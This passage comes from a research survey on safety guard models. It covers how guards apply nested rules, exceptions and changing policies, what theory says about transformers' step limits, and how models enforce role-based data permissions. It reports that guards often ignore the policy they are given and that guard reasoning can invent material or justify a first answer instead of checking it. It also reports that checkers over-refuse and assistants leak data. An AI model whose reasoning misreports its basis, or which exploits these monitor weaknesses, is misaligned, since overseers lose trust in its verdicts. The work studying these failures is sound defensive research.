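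| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | One rule at a time | 58.3 | 53.4 | 21.9 |

At level 1, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 12.1 on whole policies and 64.7 on single rules. It had the same parameters in both tests, so it was large enough to apply many exceptions and conditions when given the relevant rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is putting the whole policy together as well as understanding each rule. At level 2, the same change raised the model's score by 25 points, but only to 27.2, so gathering the rules did not make the fictional concepts easy to apply.

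The per-rule evaluation changes several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the task caused the difficulty. The guard reads less text, doesn't have to find the exceptions that bear on a rule, and answers yes or no instead of writing a list. Writing a list cannot be the whole problem, since the guard also had to write one at level 0 and scored 56.8. But a list is harder to write when rules interact. If an exception waives a base rule and the chatbot then violates the exception, a guard that names the base rule instead has found a real problem but still makes two errors, because it misses the exception and wrongly includes the base rule. Training guards to report violations in the required way might recover some of the lost points without a larger network.

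Model size made less difference than judging one rule at a time. At level 1, the 120-billion-parameter guard beat the 20-billion-parameter one by 3 points on whole policies and by 11 on single rules. Judging one rule at a time added 53 points for the larger guard and 45 for the smaller one.

Other guards have scores only for the per-rule test, and those scores did not rise consistently with size. At level 1, FlexGuard, with 8 billion parameters, scored 25.8. DynaGuard, which also has 8 billion parameters and reads operators' own rules, scored 1.4. ShieldLM, with 14 billion, scored 0.3. These guards differ in their training data, age and answer format, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to train one design in several sizes on the same data and run both tests on every version. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models come closest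 to this, but two sizes are not enough to show a trend, and neither model is compact.

Judging rules separately also means running the guard about 29 times for a typical level 1 policy instead of once, which offsets part of the compute saved by using a small model.

### Reasoning effort and typical errors

Extra reasoning helped most where rules interact. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting, its graded score barely changed at level 0 but rose by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 points at level 2. This fits with Na's results, which found that extra reasoning gave no benefit on ordinary safety benchmarks, since these mostly require a single judgement.

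The researchers also gave 900 of the cases to models running inside coding agents, which let a model work through a task in several steps and check its intermediate results. In Claude Code, which had not been adapted to safety work, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 52.6 to 62.0 at level 1 and from 35.4 to 42.6 at level 2, but only from 74.2 to 75.5 at level 0.

The typical error varied by level. At level 0, most errors concerned rules for which the conversation contained clear evidence, and few concerned distractors. Models often matched a keyword regardless of who had said it or in what sense. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged the chatbot for a claim that the chatbot had only attributed to someone else or had denied.

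At level 1, exceptions became the largest source of errors for most models, although they make up only about a fifth of the rules. Models commonly applied an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled its trigger, and missed other details that ruled it out. They then waived the base rule when they should have enforced it, or reported a violation of an exception that did not apply. In the hospital, a model making this mistake would treat the word "urgent" in a nurse's request as proof of an emergency.

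Conditional rules caused more of the errors at level 2, especially for weaker models. GPT-5.5 handled one kind of conditional rule correctly at level 1 but failed on the same kind at level 2, where it was written in fictional vocabulary. It listed the conditional rules as violated instead of using them to decide whether the chatbot had violated the base rules they modified. The logic was the same at both levels, so the number of logical steps cannot explain this failure. More likely, learning the new terms made it harder for the model to keep track of which rule modified which.

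### Relations between rules in real platform policies

SafePyramid's policies are invented, but a similar weakness appeared with rules from real platforms. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, broke down the published content policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 elementary rules. They then classified 92 relations between the rules into four types:

- Override: one rule replaces the effect of another. A platform may forbid footage of violence but allow it when the person posting it condemns the violence.
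- Gating: one rule applies only if another condition holds, such as a ban on violent footage that covers only posts celebrating the violence.
- Threshold: one rule shifts the boundary of another, for instance by allowing content with a warning label.
- Independent: both rules are relevant, but neither affects the other.

The benchmark has 2,166 image-text pairs about nudity, dangerous behaviour or graphic injuries. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each labelled every case twice. Experts settled every case where the four labels differed and checked 300 of the cases where all four matched.

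The models' four tasks were to identify the rules that a case satisfies, name the relations between rules in a policy, say whether the available evidence is enough to decide a case, and give the verdict once they have the missing context. The scores are F1 averaged over the possible answers, except in the last column, which gives the share of cases in which the model got the verdict right in every context.

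| Model | Rules satisfied | Relations | Enough evidence? | Verdict with context | Right in every context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.8 | 35.2 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 6.0% |
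| LLaVAGuard-7B | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8% |
| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2% |

LLaVAGuard, a safety model, was better than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL at spotting which rules a case satisfies, but it almost completely failed to name the relations between rules, scoring zero on every type except gating. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. Lu and colleagues suggest that safety training can make a model better at recognizing harm while weakening, or at least failing to preserve, its ability to reason about a policy's structure. However, the two models have different base models, so the comparison doesn't prove that safety training caused LLaVAGuard's low relation scores. Those scores also rest on only 92 relations, so a handful of them could noticeably change the result for one type.

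Training also seems to matter more than size among the Qwen models. The newer 4-billion-parameter model beat the older 7-billion-parameter one on every task.

Judging whether the evidence is enough is closely related to the error floor. In 1,248 of the 2,166 cases, the verdict depends on an audience or purpose that the input doesn't state, so the correct answer is that the case can't be decided yet. Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the smallest models, scored best, perhaps partly because it called cases undecidable more readily. Lu and colleagues also showed models the text alone and the image alone. When neither was enough, even combined, Qwen3-VL-4B was right in 50.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 10.6%. When each was enough by itself, Qwen3-VL-4B was right in 0.7% and GPT-5.4 in 16.2%. A model that called every case undecidable would score about 37 on the whole task, just below Gemini 3.1.

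When they had the missing context, several models gave the right verdict fairly often in a single context, but none was right in every context for more than 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for human experts. A model can thus reach a plausible verdict on a picture for an adult audience but fail to account correctly for a change to an audience of children.

Giving the models the elementary rules and their relations changed their scores for judging the evidence by between −3.8 and +5.5 points, and prompting them to reason first changed the scores by between −4.4 and +2.2. More reasoning effort did raise scores on SafePyramid, but that task is different. It requires combining a list of rules, which takes several steps that a model can write down. Noticing that a fact is missing may depend more on how readily a model leaves a question open.

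### How many steps a nested policy takes

A guard that answers in a single pass has a fixed number of layers, but policies with little nesting need only a few. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network unit can compute "a AND b" by checking whether a + b exceeds 1.5, and "a OR b" by checking whether a + b exceeds 0.5. Once the network has worked out the facts, it needs three layers of these units to apply the hospital policy. The first computes "emergency AND reason", the second computes the two bracketed conditions, and the third combines them. Additional rules require more units per layer, but they require more layers only if they nest conditions more deeply.

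Two layers are enough for a guard model to evaluate a chain of exceptions of any length, provided the policy lists the exceptions in order. For example, a policy might say that a nurse may not open another ward's records, unless there is an emergency, unless the patient has opted out of emergency access, unless the patient's life is in danger. The verdict depends only on which condition is the first to fail. If there is an emergency and the patient has opted out, but the patient's life is not in danger, the nurse may not open the records. One layer can check every possible stopping point at the same time, and the next can read off the verdict. If each exception refers to another by number, the guard also has to follow the references.

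Policies that branch at every level are harder to apply because each condition depends on further conditions. A guard model can have enough layers for a policy fixed in advance, but if the operator supplies the policy at runtime, the model has to evaluate whatever nested formula it contains.

Computer scientists study this problem with circuits, networks of simple logic gates. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that a transformer that answers in a single pass can do no more than a circuit in the class TC0. Such a circuit has the same number of layers for inputs of any length. Each gate may count votes from any number of other gates, and the number of gates may grow as a power of the input length. In the class NC1, each gate has a limited number of inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Everything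 in TC0 is also in NC1. Evaluating nested formulas is "NC1-complete", meaning it is as hard as any problem in NC1. So if NC1 is larger than TC0, no single-pass transformer can evaluate every nested policy.

Most researchers expect NC1 to be larger than TC0, but nobody seems to have proved it. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, still listed the question in August 2026, and Altabaa's group treated the separation as a conjecture in October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released that month, and none of the titles refers to this separation. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not supply a technique for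 separating traditional classes such as TC0 and NC1.

The limit has been proved under stricter assumptions. The TC0 bound allows numerical precision to grow slowly with input length. *LED* (2026), summarizing earlier results, notes that a single-pass transformer with constant precision falls into a smaller class, AC0. A theorem from the 1980s shows that AC0 circuits cannot determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Because that question can be rewritten as a nested formula of manageable length, no guard in AC0 can evaluate every nested formula. The proof does not affect shallow policies, because the units that compute AND and OR still fit within AC0.

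Both limits concern policies that grow indefinitely, so neither gives a depth at which a particular guard fails. A policy that branches in two at each of ten levels already refers to 1,024 facts, and even small language models usually have a few dozen layers. SafePyramid's policies have about 30 rules, and their exceptions and conditions mostly modify base rules directly, so the poor scores on these policies must have some other cause.

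### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning removes the fixed limit on steps, because the network reads the tokens it has already written before it produces the next one. It can evaluate a nested policy by starting with the innermost conditions, writing down each intermediate verdict and working outwards. An earlier theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that a transformer needs only about one written token for each step taken by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A simple program can evaluate a nested formula in time proportional to its length, so a transformer can evaluate a policy using a number of tokens proportional to the policy's length.

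*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that longer reasoning lets transformers solve more problems. For an input of length n, let r(n) be the number of reasoning tokens, growing at least as fast as n. For any ε > 0, transformers with about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens can solve some problems that no transformer with about r(n) tokens can. The proof doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. But it doesn't identify any safety rule among the harder problems, and a nested policy needs only the shortest reasoning that the theorem covers.

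Very brief reasoning doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves this for reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. At that length, there are so few possible pieces of reasoning that a circuit can check all of them at once. For example, 12 symbols with two choices each can form only 4,096 strings. A guard that writes a dozen words before its verdict may still benefit in practice, but this kind of theory does not predict that it will.

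The total amount of computation can matter as well as the number of steps. Ball and colleagues proved in July 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models, no filter that uses much less computation than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models did very badly on whole policies with exceptions, even though they reason in writing and so aren't subject to the single-pass limit. Writing out the steps did not ensure that they found the right rules or combined them correctly.

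Training can also fail to find a solution that a network could represent. Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories, including the TC0 bound, with the performance of small transformers and large language models. The theories were right much more often when they predicted that a task was hard than when they predicted that it was easy. Determining whether a string has an odd number of 1s is easy according to the TC0 bound and hard according to several of the other theories. The small transformers failed at this task and could not even fit their training examples, which suggests that the problem was the training process rather than what the network can express.

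## Do guard models change their verdict when the policy changes?

Guard models often keep the same verdict when the policy changes, even if developers built them to read a policy at runtime. In tests from 2026, guards kept blocking content after researchers deleted the only rule against it. Much of the problem comes from training, since models of unchanged size followed the policy far more closely after training on examples in which the right verdict depended on it.

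### How a guard can score well without using the policy

Suppose the hospital trains one guard for both its wards and its patient app, and supplies the relevant policy with every message. The two policies differ only on maximum doses and a few other subjects, which come up in 2% of messages. For the other 98%, the guard can learn the verdict from the message alone. If the messages on these subjects come equally often with each policy, a guard that ignores the policy gets half of them wrong, or 1% of all messages. Learning to use the policy can therefore raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, so training barely rewards it. A guard that ignores the policy would also score 99% on a test with the same mix of messages.

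*SingGuard* (2026), a report on a family of guards from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, describes the same shortcut. Guards trained under one policy learn to link patterns in the content to fixed labels, so putting a new policy in the prompt may not change their verdict.

A more revealing test keeps the content the same and changes the policy so that the right verdict changes too. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right.

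### DynaGuard and DynaBench

Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard to enforce rules that operators write themselves. For its training data, DynaBench, they wrote about 500 rules by hand, on subjects such as discounts and returns. They used language models to expand these to 5,000, then combined the rules into 40,000 policies. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between a chatbot and a user, who sometimes pressed the chatbot to break a rule. GPT-4o judged the conversation against one rule at a time, and a conversation that broke any rule counted as a violation. Human reviewers checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

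The test set has 543 other conversations, with an average of 13.8 rules per policy. None of these rules appears in the training set. Some policies are stricter than usual notions of harm, and others allow content that a standard guard might block, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

DynaGuard takes the rules and the conversation and returns a pass or a fail, optionally with reasoning before the verdict or an explanation after it. To build it, Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 40,000 DynaBench examples and 40,000 examples from ordinary safety datasets, then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 more from the same mixture.

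Guards with fixed taxonomies did well on six ordinary safety benchmarks but very badly on DynaBench, as these F1 scores show:

| Model | Average of six safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before DynaGuard training | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 81.1 | 73.1 |

Another experiment varied the training data while keeping the model size fixed. Qwen3-4B scored 26.7 on DynaBench before any extra training and 33.3 after training on ordinary safety data. After training on 40,000 DynaBench examples that had labels but no written reasoning, it scored 75.9.

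DynaGuard's explanations also helped another model follow instructions. When Ministral-8B broke an instruction, DynaGuard treated the instruction as a policy and explained the violation, and Ministral tried again. This raised Ministral's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three guards with fixed taxonomies did not improve its accuracy when used the same way.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI made the two gpt-oss-safeguard models by training its general gpt-oss models to reason from a supplied policy to a label. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The smaller model has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The operator sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high and receives the full written reasoning along with the label.

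OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test that gave each model several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. The larger guard was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. The general models they were trained from scored 32.5% and 32.1%, so the training added 11 to 14 points without adding parameters. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal guard scored 52.2%.

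The model's written reasoning is not reliable evidence that its verdict followed the policy. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied.

### Removing and reordering the rules

In *LPG* (May 2026), Nanxi Li, Zhengyue Zhao and Chaowei Xiao tested more directly whether guards use the rules they receive. They took DynaBench conversations that broke one or more rules and deleted only those rules from the policy, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe.

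In a separate test on GuardSet-X, they reversed or shuffled the list of rules. A single rule decides each case in this dataset, so the order should make no difference.

| Model | Verdict changed to safe after deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, new orders | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
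| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard had the best accuracy with the rules in their original order, but it did worst after the deletions and lost the most accuracy, 7.4 points, when the order changed. When the researchers removed every rule, all three models classified almost everything as safe, so DynaGuard did not ignore the policy altogether. Its verdicts seem to have depended on whether a policy was present, but too little on which rules were in it.

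Hoover and colleagues' data may explain this. They wrote each conversation to go with its own policy, so DynaGuard rarely had to judge the same conversation under two policies. When a user presses a chatbot for a discount, that is a strong hint that the policy forbids discounts, and a guard can learn to rely on such hints.

A guard that called everything safe would give the right answer after every rule deletion, and Qwen3-4B leans towards "safe", so its 64% may overstate how well it follows policy changes. Some of DynaGuard's unchanged verdicts may also have been correct, if a remaining rule covered the same conduct. Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that training on policies weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. However, they did not measure that loss directly, because they compared DynaGuard with Qwen3-4B rather than Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. A shortage of parameters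 is unlikely to explain DynaGuard's weaker result after deletions, because Qwen3-4B did better at half the size.

### Reasoning in ten latent tokens

Written reasoning helped Qwen3-4B in both tests, but it took about 8 seconds per verdict. Li, Zhao and Xiao therefore trained a guard, also called LPG, to do a shorter version of the reasoning without writing it out.

LPG uses a small added network to convert the last layer's vector directly into the next input, called a latent token, instead of generating a word and feeding it back in. It produces four latent tokens about the user's intent and six about the relevant rules, then generates a short verdict that includes any violated rule. Each latent token takes one pass through the model, so LPG makes ten more passes than a guard that answers immediately.

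To train LPG, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model write out the reasoning behind each correct verdict. LPG learned to match, at the moment of its verdict, the internal state of a model given the full written reasoning. Removing this part of the training lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. LPG's latent tokens also had to hold enough information to reconstruct a summary of the reasoning. Nearly every example had a newly drawn and shuffled list of rules, so LPG could not rely on a rule's position.

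The researchers tested LPG on a version of DynaBench in which many policies were shuffled and some had the violated rules removed. Qwen3-4B, the model LPG is based on, was right in 63.1% of cases. Training on the new data without latent tokens raised this to 68.1%, and adding ten latent tokens for hidden reasoning raised it to 72.2%. The new data contributed slightly more than the latent tokens. A verdict took 0.75 seconds on average across the two main benchmarks.

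DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8% on the same modified test, so LPG's lead was very small. On GuardSet-X the lead was 15 points, but LPG had trained on other examples from that dataset and DynaGuard had not. Li, Zhao and Xiao do not report how often LPG's own verdict changes after a violated rule is deleted, which would have been the most direct test of their remedy.

### One picture under several policies

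Two benchmarks from 2026 use pictures to test the same ability. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 62 pairs of pictures, each made up of an unsafe picture and a copy edited to change only the offending detail, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled every picture under five policies. The most permissive policy allows all the pictures, while the strictest, which forbids even a kiss, makes 59% of them unsafe.

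Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads pictures and text, allowed only 47% of the pictures under the most permissive policy, which allows them all. Ordinary supervised training on that policy's labels raised this to 100%, but the model's F1 score fell to zero under each of the other four policies. Every training label was "safe", so the model learned to answer "safe" whatever the policy. Training on the strictest policy instead raised the F1 score under that policy from 70.3 to 84.4, but the model then allowed only 41% of the pictures under the most permissive one.

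Reinforcement learning lowered scores less than supervised training did. Piao and colleagues compared it with QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard that had supervised training on the same data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.7 across the five policies without any safety training, compared with 45.6 after reinforcement learning and 32.8 for QwenGuard. Adding edited pictures to the reinforcement learning raised the score to 49.4, only 0.7 above the original model. The benchmark is small, so minor differences between these scores may not mean much.

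*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, PolicyShiftBench, which has 265 pictures and 2,000 combinations of picture and policy. All but three of the pictures are allowed under some policies and blocked under others. Three models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it showed a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Ordinary code then applied each policy to those facts to produce the labels, so only a change of policy can change a picture's label.

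The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases with the same picture and type of risk but opposite correct verdicts. The score is the share of pairs in which a model gets both verdicts right, averaged over the groups of cases that share a picture and type of risk. A guard that ignores the policy scores 0%, and tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25% on average.

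| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

All six existing specialised guards scored below 11 on policy shifts, much worse than coin tosses, because they usually gave both cases in a pair the same verdict. Song and colleagues take GuardReasoner's F1 score of 59.2 as a sign that a model can detect risky pictures without following the policy. Even that may be too generous to GuardReasoner, because about half the cases call for blocking, so a guard that blocked everything would have an F1 score of about 67.

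### Training on the same content with opposite labels

Developers can make the policy matter more in training by including the same content with opposite labels under different policies, much as Mistral AI did with Shieldstral's paired questions. If the two labels are equally common for each text, a guard that ignores the policy is wrong half the time, compared with 1% in the hospital example, so learning to use the policy reduces its errors much more.

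Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, call this contradictory example training. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech and drug sales, then wrote four major variants of each policy, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also wrote minor variants that removed a single definition, such as one of the groups that a hate-speech policy protects. Each subject had up to 25 policies, and the researchers labelled the same texts under each policy.

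The method works only if the policies are clear. If a policy forbids "offensive content", a guard can do well by relying on a general sense of what is offensive. The researchers therefore had a language model reword each policy, labelled the texts under both wordings, and examined the texts whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 90. They also left out rules that depend on facts outside the text, such as whether a claim is true, so CoPE's training does not address missing context.

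CoPE has 9 billion parameters and answers with a single token. It builds on Google's Gemma 2, as does ShieldGemma, a guard with a fixed taxonomy. The version of ShieldGemma in this comparison also has 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is a much larger model from 2024. The table gives F1 scores:

| Test set | CoPE | ShieldGemma | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 80 | 87 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 85 | 82 |
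| Self-harm | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Harassment | 73 | 52 | 30 |
| Hate speech (Ethos, an outside benchmark) | 84 | 82 | 84 |

The lead authors work at Zentropi, the company that released CoPE, so these are a vendor's own figures. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept some texts and policy variants out of training, but they used their own policies and labels for most of the test sets. On Ethos, CoPE's lead over ShieldGemma shrank to two points. The scores also don't measure how often CoPE changes its verdict on a text when the policy changes, which is what the training was meant to improve.

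The SingGuard team used a similar method for conversations that may include pictures. They widened rules, narrowed them or added exemptions, then worked out the label again under the edited policy. Their benchmark has 2,000 examples of changed policies, and the right verdict stays the same in half of them, so a guard that never changed its verdict would get 50% right. Across the team's tests of changing policies, Qwen3-VL-8B had an accuracy of 64.7%, while SingGuard reached 74.2% when it checked each rule in writing. The written checks may have contributed to the gain along with the new data.

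SingGuard begins with "safe" or "unsafe" and may then reason before giving a final verdict. *SingGuard* reports that after supervised training, this reasoning could justify the first answer instead of checking the policy. The team therefore left the first answer out of the reinforcement-learning update and rewarded only the final verdict, so the model could earn reward by correcting a wrong first answer.

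PolicyShiftGuard puts the comparison between policies into the training loss. Song and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL models on policies in random order, then on pairs in which one policy blocks a picture and another allows it. Let s₁ be the model's score for "block" under the blocking policy and s₂ its score under the allowing policy. The added loss is

max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂)),

where m is the gap that the developers want between the two scores. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.3 and 2.0, the loss is 0.7. A guard that ignores the policy has equal scores and always incurs the full loss m, however well it recognises weapons or nudity.

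This loss mattered more than the extra examples. The 7-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 72.9 after the first stage. Further training on the pairs lowered the score to 59.2 without the added loss and raised it to 76.9 with it. Training the model to write out its reasoning gave only 64.6, so the benefit of written reasoning for Qwen3-4B did not carry over to this task.

### Large gains without extra parameters

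Training alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on policy shifts from 4.8 to 72.1 and Qwen3-4B's score on DynaBench from 26.7 to 75.9. A lack of capacity cannot have caused the errors that training corrected, because each model has the same number of parameters as before. Part of each gain may come from flagging violations more readily or answering in the right format, but a lack of capacity did not cause the earlier missed violations or formatting errors either.

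A model could memorise the verdicts that go with a few known policies, so the gain must also hold under unfamiliar policies to show that the model can follow policies in general. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in 86.3% of cases under policies of the kind it had trained on and in 69.9% under new ones, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3%. PolicyShiftGuard-7B still did better on the paired measure under new policies, scoring 70.4 against Gemini's 55.9, so it had learned more than a list of verdicts.

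The errors that remain after training could have several causes. People reached 90% accuracy under the new policies, so unclear pictures and doubtful labels probably explain only part of PolicyShiftGuard's shortfall. Model size may explain some of the rest. SingGuard's 2-billion-parameter model trailed its 8-billion-parameter model most on new rules, exemptions and rare risks. The small model then generated its own answers and was trained on the large model's probabilities for each token. This made it better at following changed policies, so at least part of its deficit had also come from training.

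## How well do models respect permissions that depend on who asks and who receives?

Language models often pass information to people who should not have it, both when the prompt lists the permissions and when it leaves the norms unstated. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 rely on the assistant itself to withhold information, and only a few add a separate guard. The better guards reduced leaks but also withheld information that the recipient needed. Training sharply changed how much several models leaked while their size stayed the same, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the leaks that training removed.

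### Roles and flows of information

Organisations usually manage permissions through role-based access control. An administrator gives each user one or more roles, such as ward nurse or billing clerk, and gives each role a set of permissions. A user may open an item if at least one of their roles has permission for it.

This is a pair rule. If each user has one role, everyone with the same role has the same row in the permission matrix. With four roles there are at most four different rows, so vectors with four entries are enough for any number of users. Each role gets its own axis, and each item's vector lists the verdicts for the four roles as +1 or −1. An additive score still fails when two roles can each open something that the other cannot. For example, a billing clerk may see the name and insurer of every patient, while a ward nurse may see complete records, but only on her ward.

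Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, holds that a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of its social context. Whether it does depends on the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the terms of transmission. A doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but may send it to the patient's employer only if the patient consents. The patient may tell the employer himself.

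The verdict can therefore depend on a combination of five things. If each has ten possible values, there are 100,000 kinds of flow, although norms with a clear pattern take far less space to store than a table of that size. Tests usually hold some of the five fixed. If an assistant always writes on behalf of one user about that same user, mainly the type of information and the task it serves, including the recipient, can vary, so the norm is a pair rule again.

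### Permissions that interact

OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models follow role-based rules. The prompt contains a user's permissions and a request, and the model grants full access, partial access or none. Industry professionals helped choose 40 types of permission, including budget limits, session time-outs and restrictions to certain countries. Easy requests involve one permission, medium requests three and hard requests five.

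Accuracy fell steeply as the number of permissions increased. Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) answered 46% of easy requests and 13% of hard ones correctly, while Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) answered 66% and 22% correctly. GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time, had F1 scores for the three answers of 72 to 86 on easy requests and 25 to 27 on hard ones.

Scores on the hard requests are suspiciously low. If the three answers are about equally common, guessing gives 33%, so a model that could not combine five permissions should do no worse than that. A score of 13% suggests that the models and the answer key disagreed systematically. This may be partly because models often chose partial access when the recorded answer was full access or none. The answer key may also contain mistakes. Mistral Small wrote the expected answers itself but agreed with them on only 22% of hard requests. However, reviewers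 checked the reasoning behind all 20,000 hard cases and corrected about 750.

The wording of the instructions also affects scores. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) reran OrgAccess with GPT-4o-mini and got an average F1 of 28.8 on easy requests, compared with above 60 for the same model in the original test. The original instructions explained when partial access was appropriate, while the rerun's basic version just asked for a label. Adding a second step, where the model checked an access plan against written definitions of the three answers, raised the score from 28.8 to 37.9 on easy requests and from 19.5 to 25.3 on hard ones.

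Some errors concerned facts about the world. For example, models sometimes failed to recognize that a permission covering the United States also covers Texas. A guard can make this mistake even if it handles combinations of rules perfectly.

### Who may run which database query

For their main experiment, Klisura and colleagues chose a setting where ordinary code can determine the right verdict. They took questions from Spider and BIRD, two collections of databases, and gave each database four roles. One role can read everything, another only some tables, another only some columns of each table, and the last very little. The assistant should answer a question only if the user's role can read every table and column that the answer needs. The prompt included the full policy, so the assistant didn't need to know any permissions in advance.

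They tried several arrangements. In the simplest, an assistant polices itself by reading the policy and either writing the database query or refusing. In another, one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a second model acts as a guard and checks the query against it. They also fine-tuned two of the self-policing assistants on Spider questions. The table gives F1 scores for refusals on Spider, without worked examples in the prompt:

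| Model | Polices itself | GPT-4o-mini checks its queries | Same model checks its queries | Polices itself after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion parameters) | 83.2 | 88.3 | 84.9 | – |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 71.3 | 87.1 | 65.6 | 87.8 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 59.9 | 87.4 | 66.1 | 93.3 |

Klisura and colleagues conclude that a separate check makes refusals more reliable, but much of the gain for the small models came from having GPT-4o-mini do the checking. Llama did worse when it checked its own queries in a separate step than when it made the whole decision in one step. As checkers, Llama and Mistral stopped more than 92% of the forbidden queries, but only about half of their refusals were correct, so they were barely better than a guard that refuses everything.

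The fine-tuned Mistral beat every checker in the table, so its 7 billion parameters were enough for the Spider policies. It scored only 66.3 on BIRD, which has longer policies and was not part of the training. One possible cause is that training truncated inputs at 4,096 tokens. The longest group of BIRD policies averages 22,700 characters, which probably exceeds that limit, so the model would not have been trained on complete policies of this length.

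GPT-4o-mini also did worse as a checker when policies were long. Its F1 score on BIRD fell from 90 with short policies to 69 with long ones. With long policies it still refused 97% of forbidden queries, but nearly half of its refusals were mistaken. The paper also reports a 33% leak rate for these policies, which contradicts the 97% figure, so it is not certain which kind of error increased.

If the query writer has no access to the policy, it may use a forbidden column when a permitted one would answer the question equally well. A separate checker is right to reject that query, but the user loses an answer she was entitled to. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) counts both such refusals and leaks as failures. A better checker cannot prevent these refusals, so the writer needs access to the policy too.

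A guard can be much smaller than these checkers. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) put ModernBERT, an encoder with about 0.15 billion parameters, in front of a language model to decide on access. On one set of requests with a simple organisation chart, this setup was right 92% of the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was right 75% of the time alone and 79% with a second language model checking it. With a more office-like chart, the encoder and the pair of language models both scored about 87%. The encoder's decisions were nearly as good for new roles as for familiar ones, so it had probably done more than memorise decisions.

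### Norms that nobody writes down

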